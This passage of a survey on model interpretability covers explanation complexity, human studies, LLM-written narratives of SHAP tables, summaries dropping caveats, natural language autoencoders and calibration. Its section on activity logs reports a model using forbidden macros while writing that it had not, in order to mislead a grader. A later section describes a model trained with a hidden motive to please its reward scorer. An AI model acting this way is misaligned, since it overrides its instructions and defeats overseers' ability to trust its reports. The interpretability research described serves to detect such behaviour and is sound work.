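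Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is hard for two reasons. First, a model with 100 inputs has about 75 million candidate sets of five. Second, checking even one of them exactly can mean counting over about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to fill in the other 95 inputs. The combined problem is among the hardest in a class called NP^PP, which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

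Random sampling mostly solves the checking problem. An interpreter can fix the five inputs, run the model on 1,000 random fillings and report that the output stayed the same in 960 of them, an estimate accurate to about one percentage point. Finding a short explanation remains hard. An explanation that lists all d inputs is at most d times as long as necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a length within d^(1−α) times the shortest, for any α above zero, unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. With 10,000 pixels and α = 0.5, the factor is 100, so where five pixels would be enough, a fast algorithm cannot in general guarantee even a list of 500 or fewer.

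*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves, under a slightly stronger assumption, that the same difficulty arises for decision trees, which a person can follow from top to bottom. A short reason for one output may therefore be hard to find even in the kind of model Rudin prefers. An easier goal is a list from which no entry can be dropped, although a shorter list with different entries might exist. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that an algorithm can find such lists quickly for decision trees, under a relaxed definition of relevance.

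All these theorems concern worst cases, and the proofs rely on specially constructed models. Trained networks may be easier, and Macdonald and colleagues take the theorems to justify methods that work well without guarantees. In practice an interpreter can show that a short list is sufficient, but usually not that it is the shortest.

### How much detail people can use

The mathematics counts inputs or bits, but people have limited attention. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some saw the model's formula, with its weight for each feature, and others saw only its inputs and output. The model used either two or eight features.

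In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the mistake, corrected it less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

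The effect disappeared in the third experiment. Participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, which may have made them notice the unusual apartment. The fourth experiment tested this by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people shown the formula corrected the model less than the others did, as before, but with it the two groups did about equally well. The warning also improved estimates overall.

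Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. The first two experiments support this explanation, since participants who saw the full eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model's output, following its good predictions and estimating prices. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and a formula with two weights is not much information. The formula may instead have drawn attention away from the apartment. Either way, one sentence about the case helped participants correct the model's errors more than a complete and faithful account of the model did. The participants were members of the public, and professional valuers might have noticed the bathrooms without help.

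Longer explanations also take more time to use, though some additions slow people down more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people lists of rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one or work out whether a change would affect it. Each extra line added about one second to the time for a correct answer, while each newly defined concept added about six. Naming a concept and referring back to it added 8 to 13 seconds compared with spelling it out each time. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

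An interpreter that invents a term to save words may take up more of the reader's time than it saves, because the reader has to learn the term. A term the reader already knows doesn't have this problem. A physician, for example, can read "scar from surgery" quickly because she learned its meaning long ago.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence against padding an explanation. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of decision support for breast cancer, found that concise, visually clear explanations showed the most promise for reducing mental effort, while the condition with the most complex information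 increased it.

Leaving out the explanation entirely sometimes works well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely on the AI more than a bare prediction did, largely in cases where the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations had a small benefit, raising the rate at which people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Splitting the advice into its component parts, another way of adding detail, made people less likely to override it when it was wrong.

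### Why this rather than that

If an explanation must be short, the interpreter needs a principle for choosing what to keep. Miller, whom Treviso and Martins quote, observed in 2019 that people rarely give all the causes of an event and instead select those they consider most relevant. He also argued that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" and leaves out everything the two cases have in common.

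The lender's model shows how much this can shorten an explanation. Suppose the refused applicant asks why a colleague got a loan. The colleague's attributions are identical except that debts contribute −0.2 instead of −0.9, which makes the total +0.45. The full explanation of either decision has ten entries, but the two differ in only one. "Your debts are higher" accounts for the entire gap of 0.70, so it leaves out nothing the applicant asked about.

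Which features explain the refusal depends on which applicant is used for comparison. Another successful applicant might have the same income, debts and employment but none of the seven minor problems, for a total of +0.8. The difference between her result and the refusal is due entirely to the minor features that the top-three list omitted. Both explanations are true, so the interpreter has to find out which comparison the decision-maker cares about.

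Ordinary attributions also contain a comparison, though readers may not notice it. SHAP, for example, explains why this patient's score differs from the average patient's. But a physician may want to know why the model's output points to cancer rather than an old scar. Both cast a shadow on a radiograph, so the shadow might top the SHAP list without explaining this. The explanation might be the shadow's irregular edge.

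Few studies directly test contrastive explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) comes closest. In it, 288 people each judged eight loan requests with different kinds of AI help. Some received counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse the prediction. Participants found these harder to understand than other explanations, but they experienced less mental load and relied on the AI more, particularly when it was right. Lists of important features did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of AI help. The study compared formats rather than lengths, so we can't tell whether people benefited from the contrast or from having less to read.

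## Language models that write the explanation

Few loan applicants would know what to make of an attribution of +0.135, so developers increasingly use language models to turn these numbers into prose. Language models also summarise long documents and records of what other models did, and a method from 2026 uses them to describe activations in words. In each case the language model adds a step of interpretation, and how easily anyone can catch its mistakes depends on the material. A program can check a paragraph against a table of attributions, entry by entry. Checking a summary against a long text takes more judgement, and nobody can read an activation to see whether a description of it is right.

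### From a table to a paragraph

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two parts, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One part, the Narrator, receives a sentence about what the model being explained predicts and a list of features with their values and SHAP contributions. In the paper's example, a house's living area of 2,090 square feet contributes 16,382.07 to its predicted price, and the Narrator writes that the living space increases the price by about $16,400. Users can supply a few hand-written narratives to show the style they want.

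The Grader then scores the narrative. Accuracy is 1 if everything in the narrative matches the table and 0 if anything doesn't. Completeness is 2 if the narrative gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if some values or directions are missing, and 0 if a whole feature is. Fluency runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the hand-written examples. Conciseness also runs from 0 to 4 and depends on the number of words per feature. With the weights in the paper, each measure is worth up to four points:

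total = 4 × accuracy + 2 × completeness + fluency + conciseness

The Grader's judgments matched the human accuracy labels for 96% of 50 narratives, and it passed one of the 16 inaccurate ones.

The total score can rise while accuracy falls. When the prompt had no examples, the narratives scored the full 4 points for accuracy but only 0.85 for conciseness, for a total of 11.3. With five hand-written examples, the total rose to 13.7 but accuracy fell to 3.1, which means the Grader rejected more than a fifth of the narratives as inaccurate. A developer choosing between these two prompts by total score would have picked the less accurate one. The best total, 15.0, came from combining one hand-written example with three that the Grader had approved, with an accuracy of 3.8.

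Some of the Grader's rejections were mistakes. It marked down narratives that used phrases such as "the larger file size", probably because it had no average to compare the size with. It also rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o cautious about poisonous mushrooms.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues replaced the overall verdict with narrower checks. A language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP table and records each feature's rank, its value and the direction in which it pushed the output. A simple program then compares these entries with the table. Sign accuracy, for example, is the share of features whose direction matches. To test whether the method catches errors, the team shuffled the contributions in 60 tables before a model narrated them, and the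 method flagged all 60 narratives. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that the researchers had written, and seven of those eight contained a mistake or an ambiguity.

With ordinary tables, the four language models in the study got at least 96% of the directions right. The team then reversed the directions, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. Models that followed the reversed table should have agreed with the original table only about 4% of the time, but they agreed 15% to 31% of the time. They had apparently changed some of the implausible entries back into plausible ones. This is a serious fault in a tool for finding errors, because an engineer looking for an error like the network's reliance on the word "portable" needs to see the entries that make no sense.

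### Plausible falsehoods

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) found the same tendency with ordinary tables. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and admission to law school. Sign accuracy ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, a credit history labelled "critical" counted in applicants' favour in the German credit data, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way.

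Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Some narrators even invented facts to justify the decision. They told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few.

These mistakes affected women more than men. In the data on employees, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Experience in that range was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so the narrator gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. An interpreter can therefore give one group worse explanations without responding to anyone's sex. Hiding sex from the narrator would not help, because the error comes from the years of experience.

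Better narrators largely solve this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group disparities in faithfulness. But 38% of Claude's narratives for non-white law-school applicants, and 12% of those for white applicants, included a disclaimer that race or gender had played no part in the decision. The disclaimer was true, because the decision model had not received either feature, but it took up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives with the disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the less important features, compared with 23.6% for those without it.

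A narrator can also correct its work when given feedback. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, gave the narrator the results of the extraction test and asked for a rewrite. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and checker, the number of unfaithful narratives out of 100 fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after another. The same extraction step supplied the feedback and counted the remaining errors, so any error it consistently missed would have been neither corrected nor counted. He and Martens mostly noticed the checker reporting errors in correct narratives instead. Having five models vote on how to interpret each narrative improved the results for four of the five narrators. Adding another model to polish the prose made the order of importance less accurate on four of the five datasets.

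### What the writer adds to the table

A narrative can match its table and still contain unchecked claims. If a table shows that a football team's fouls lowered its chance of an award, the narrator may add that people generally dislike aggressive play. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call this an assumption, meaning outside knowledge that the narrator uses to explain why a feature mattered. The table contains only the size and direction of the effect, so comparing the narrative with it can't show whether the assumption is right.

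They tried to detect unreasonable assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. This worked on isolated sentences. Perplexity rose for all but five of 47 assumptions that the researchers rewrote to be less reasonable. But it did not rise consistently in narratives based on the reversed tables, and for some narrators it fell. The narrators had probably made the unreasonable assumptions sound sensible.

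Medical narratives contain many such additions. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its narrator receives the SHAP contributions, the patient's measurements and clinical notes, a medical terminology and a list of clinical thresholds. One narrative attributes the patient's low oxygen to a probable build-up of fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. SHAP produces neither diagnoses nor advice. The diagnosis might have come from the notes, but a physician couldn't tell, because the prompt forbids the narrator to mention SHAP or attribution. She might think the predictive model had detected fluid in the lungs when it had only used an oxygen reading.

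The system limits this risk by using ordinary code to write the sections that list the contributions and measurements. The language model may combine the evidence only in the closing interpretation. Even so, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the model added information they could not trace to any of its sources. A smaller model sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither.

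They also measured how much of the attribution the narratives covered. Over 30 runs, the features in the narrative accounted for an average of 94.2% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. That total excludes contributions below 0.01 and a group of abstract features that have no clinical name. A stricter measure, which counts a feature only if its name, value and direction are correct, gave 71.8%. The stricter figure is more useful to a physician, since a narrative can name an important feature but get its direction wrong.

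Another language model rated the narratives 0.81 out of 1 for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness, against 0.56 for a plain text version of the SHAP results. Clinicians have not yet evaluated the narratives. High ratings may not show that a narrative is useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that well-rated narratives did not make language-model judges more accurate on any of five tasks.

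### Summaries that drop the qualifications

A summary of a long text cannot be checked against a list of correct entries, and it can mislead without containing an obvious error. For example, if a model found 90% of tumours in 400 patients at one hospital, the summary "The model finds 90% of tumours" keeps the number but extends the result to all patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in language models' summaries of scientific papers. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised,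 an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the models' summaries had, which is three and a half times the human rate.

Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. The article puts the number of summaries at 4,900. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and testing models for overgeneralisation before using them.

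Readers may disagree about what a general statement means. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many patients benefit or by how much. A patient might take it to mean that statins will work for her. Scientists write this way too, so a language model may just be copying the style of its source.

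Summaries of a model's reasoning could lose qualifications in the same way. The figures for scientific papers don't apply directly, but the consequences may be worse, because users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can't check the original reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a dose is probably safe but that it could not find the patient's kidney results. If the summary reads "checked that the dose is safe", the physician won't see the caveat that would have made her look up the results.

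Reports based on activity logs can also leave out important information. These logs record what an AI agent did, such as the programs it ran and the results it received, and the agent or another model may then summarize them for a user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so a user would have received the right number without learning that the tool was broken.

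A program can catch an omission like this by comparing the report with the recorded results. A false statement in the log itself is harder to catch. In another case, researchers had told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and wrote a line in its script saying it had not. A summariser that trusted the line would have repeated the false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the model's activations that it had intended the line to mislead whoever graded the work, although nothing in its visible output revealed this.

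### Turning activations into text

They found those signs with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation from a single layer at a single token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the training tries to minimise this error:

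loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the differences between corresponding numbers are squared and added up. Researchers convert the loss into a score, the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − average activation‖²

A reconstructor that always produces the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In rate-distortion terms, the description is the message and the loss is the distortion.

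An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the team began with a warm-up. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked it to summarise what a language model would be processing at the end of each one, and trained the verbaliser to produce that summary from the corresponding activation. They trained the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair explained about 30% to 40% of the variance.

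In the main stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error directly. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its earlier way of writing. After training, the reconstructions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. The warm-up and the penalty matter because nothing in the loss requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm-up, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up.

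The descriptions have helped Anthropic find the causes of odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions referred to Russian even before "vodka" appeared in the message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

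They also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

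A further experiment weakens the explanation that the edit worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. When a user asked for an odd number but the instructions indicated a reward for even ones, Claude almost always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no numbers to copy. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

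In a more practical test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive and had another model investigate it. The motive was to please the automated system that scored its answers, which led to habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, the investigator discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it couldn't. The result depended on the choice of layer, since descriptions from a later layer did not mention the scoring system. The grading rules may also have raised the success rate, because the researchers had added a clause that gave credit for evidence from inside the model. They applied the same rules to every attempt.

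Activation Oracles answer questions about an activation, so a researcher can ask exactly what she wants to know. But a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder's verbaliser gets no question that could hint at an answer. If it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence that the model took the user for a Russian speaker than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether it did.

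### Whether a good reconstruction makes the text true

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. Reconstruction improved during training, while the rate of false statements about the input stayed roughly flat. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that wasn't in the text.

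The chronicle shows how a false statement can earn a reward. It comes from the right dynasty, so its name probably helps the reconstructor produce an activation typical of texts on that subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened most when they deleted true statements, less when they deleted false statements on a related subject, and least when they deleted unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

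There is little sign so far that the two models developed a private code, as the players in Treviso and Martins's guessing game could have. Paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Even an accurate description can leave out something important. A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance is missing, and the loss does not depend on how important the missing part is. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the activation only slightly, the verbaliser can omit it with little increase in the loss.

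The method has problems beyond these errors, and its developers raise many of them themselves. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. Given an activation from a medical record, it might guess that the model was considering a diagnosis and state the guess as fact. Simpler tools, such as probes that compute a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, have less capacity to invent things. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, it may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect the trigger.

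The warm-up is another weak point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking". The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts. Its later descriptions keep the same style, so they may read like a train of thought because of the prompt. The developers accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they have not studied carefully.

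The platform Neuronpedia worked with Anthropic to make the method available for open models. Johnny Lin and David Chanin of Neuronpedia call invented content "a significant shortcoming" and have asked other researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

The best evidence that a description is true is independent of the reconstruction score, like the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. It is hardest to get for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the figure, as it should if the descriptions reflect a real suspicion. But nobody can observe the suspicion directly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading such percentages as the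 true rate, using them only to compare situations.

In practice, they look for themes and give more weight to statements that recur across several tokens, since those are more often true. Then they try to confirm them by other means. An analyst who reports to a decision-maker should do the same, and treat a description as a lead until she finds independent evidence for it.

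## What a reported probability promises

Anyone can check a reported probability once the outcomes are known, unlike a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. A model is calibrated if, for every score p, a share p of the cases given that score have the outcome. Calibration doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a risk score separates sick patients from healthy ones, or how well a language model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

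### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Suppose three models score the same 100 patients, 60 of whom have the disease. The last column gives the AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Scores | Patients with the disease | Calibrated? | AUROC |
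|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 for all 100 | 60 of 100 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 for 60, 0.90 for 40 | 60 of 60, 0 of 40 | No | 1 |
| C | 0.90 for 60, 0.15 for 40 | 54 of 60, 6 of 40 | Yes | 0.875 |

A physician who uses the scores as reported and orders a biopsy above 0.5 will biopsy everyone under model A or model B, but only 60 patients under model C. The hospital can easily repair model B by relabelling its scores, because in its record 0.99 always meant disease and 0.90 never did. Relabelling doesn't help with model A, because that model gives everyone the same score.

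*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that researchers report discrimination more often than calibration. It recommends reporting the two separately, because figures that combine them are often less informative, and also reporting a measure of whether the model improves decisions. One combined figure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Model A scores better than model B (0.24 against 0.32), even though model B sorted the patients perfectly.

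*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 language models on 200 questions. It singles out Claude Opus 4.6 as the best, with a score of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst, with 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Discrimination may be the harder problem for language models. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, though some come from older models such as GPT-4. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

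The timing of a model's stated confidence also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 in mathematics when stated before solving a problem and 0.79 when stated afterwards. The gain for factual recall was modest.

### Chance and missing knowledge

A model can give two patients a risk of 0.60 for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even with the best possible model, two patients with the same measurements may have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what that best model is. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, give these definitions and add that a patient has no single true risk, because every choice of predictors puts her in a different group. Adding her surgical history, for example, would change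 her group and therefore her risk.

To estimate the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers often train several models on the same task and compare their outputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which H is the measure of uncertainty in bits from the rate-distortion example:

H(average probability) = average of H(each model's probability) + epistemic uncertainty

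The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. If ten models all give 0.60, the total is 0.97 bits, all of it aleatoric. If five of them give 0.95 and the other five give 0.25, the average and the total stay the same, but the aleatoric part falls to 0.55 bits and the other 0.42 is epistemic.

These figures are rough. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) argues that the epistemic term doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and recommends a similar formula based on variances instead. It also cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators performed little better than chance when the outcomes themselves were substantially random.

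If the physician has to decide at once, the split makes no difference. Her best estimate is 0.60 either way, which is above her threshold of 0.5, so she orders the biopsy. The split matters if a specialist could reread the radiograph and settle which models are right. When all ten models correctly give 0.60, a second reading wouldn't change the estimate. When they are divided, it could show that the risk is 0.95, in which case a biopsy is worth 0.95 on average, or that it is 0.25, in which case holding off is worth 0.5. If both are equally likely, waiting for the specialist is worth 0.725, compared with 0.60 for an immediate biopsy. The physician should therefore order the biopsy immediately if the models agree, but get a second reading if they are divided, as long as getting it reduces that value by less than 0.125.

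A single number doesn't show this difference, so Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, want medical models to provide an interval as well. In their example, a tool for brain injuries gives a patient a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is high. If the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891, Riley and colleagues would doubt whether the estimate was precise enough to guide a decision.

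Accounting for uncertainty can also change the best estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The model's equation gives 0.051. When they refitted the model to many resampled versions of its data and averaged the results, they got 0.047, which is below his threshold for a biopsy.

Resampling reveals only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data. When only the random sample of 10,000 training patients changed, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 0.04 on average. When everything changed, they spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 for one patient. The models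 still distinguished malignant from benign tumours well across the population, with an average AUROC above 0.9. A hospital normally has only one such model, so its physicians can't tell how much the other models' estimates would have differed.

The reasons attached to a score are estimates too. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that attributions can vary with the random samples the method draws, the background cases and the fitted model. The sampling error may be small. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reran SHAP and LIME on the same cases and measured how far each feature's share of the total attribution moved. The median was 0.09 percentage points for a sampling version of SHAP and 0.44 for LIME. But rerunning an explanation of one model can't reveal uncertainty about the model itself. If five models score a case at 0.95 and five score it at 0.25, the reasons for those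 scores probably differ too, and a stable attribution from one model wouldn't show the disagreement.

Some methods put an interval around each attribution. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) explains that when these intervals are wide and overlap, the reader can't easily tell important features from noise. Little is known about how errors in the attributions combine with errors in the data and the model. Förster and colleagues reviewed 92 papers and found that most examined one source of uncertainty in isolation.

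### Is calibrated confidence enough?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* when a decision-maker needs only a well-calibrated probability. If the physician knows nothing relevant beyond the model's inputs, the probability of disease given those inputs is the most useful thing anyone could tell her about the patient, and she can act by comparing it with her threshold. But they point out that the hospital could then expect the best decisions from automation. Organisations often keep an expert in charge because they expect her to know things the model doesn't, and a score calibrated on the model's inputs can be wrong given everything she knows.

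*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a calibrated score can even mislead the physician. Suppose she forms her own confidence that a patient has the disease before she looks at the score. In this invented example, each cell represents a quarter of the patients and gives the share of them who have the disease.

| Physician's own confidence | Model's score is 0.4 | Model's score is 0.6 |
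|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% |
| High | 20% | 80% |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. But when the physician's confidence is low, a higher score means a lower chance of disease. This could happen if her doubtful cases included many patients with old scars, and scars raised the model's score.

If she follows the score alone, she makes the right decision for 60% of patients. The best rule gets 70% right, but it requires her to biopsy doubtful patients with a score of 0.4 and not those with 0.6. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person would not do this, because if she would order a biopsy at one level of her own confidence and the model's, she would also order one if both were higher. The best rule of that kind is to biopsy only when both her confidence and the score are high, which gets 65% right. They prove that infinitely many such situations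 exist, and that the problem can arise even when the score is the exact probability given the model's inputs. "Rational" is a strong word, since anyone who had the table would do better by breaking the pattern, though in practice physicians don't have the table.

Their remedy is a condition called human-alignment. If h is the physician's confidence and b is the model's, perfect alignment means:

P(disease | h, b) ≤ P(disease | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

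When this holds, at least one of the best possible rules gives more weight to higher confidence, so she can follow her instincts without losing anything. Small violations do little harm because the maximum loss is proportional to their size. The probabilities in the table violate the condition badly. At a score of 0.4, the chance of disease falls from 60% to 20% as her confidence rises from low to high.

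Multicalibration, which researchers developed to make models fairer, requires a score to be calibrated within many groups at once. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a score calibrated within each level of the physician's confidence is also aligned with that confidence. In the example, the scores in the top row would become 0.6 and 0.4, and those in the bottom row 0.2 and 0.8. She could then apply her usual threshold and get 70% right. The drawbacks are that she has to give her opinion before the system produces a score, and that the system needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

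The evidence that alignment helps real people is still limited. In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks. With the model's help, people outperformed the model alone on only one task, recognising American cities, which was also the best aligned. The tasks differed in other ways, so they advised caution in interpreting this result. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes their subsequent experiment with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated model's confidence.

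The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was right for the pile at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. But the bias also changed what participants knew. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the same bias and multicalibrated the model's scores. This improved the final guesses by only about 2 points, perhaps because it removed less than half of the largest misalignment.

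Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a model. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure regret, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. For a person with 4 levels of confidence and a model with 10 possible scores, the learner has 40 combinations to work out. Under perfect alignment, she only needs one cut-off score for each of her 4 levels. In general, the worst-case regret after T decisions grows at least as fast as the first expression below, but under alignment an algorithm can keep it to the order of the second:

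without alignment: √(human levels × model scores × T)

with alignment: √(human levels × T × log T)

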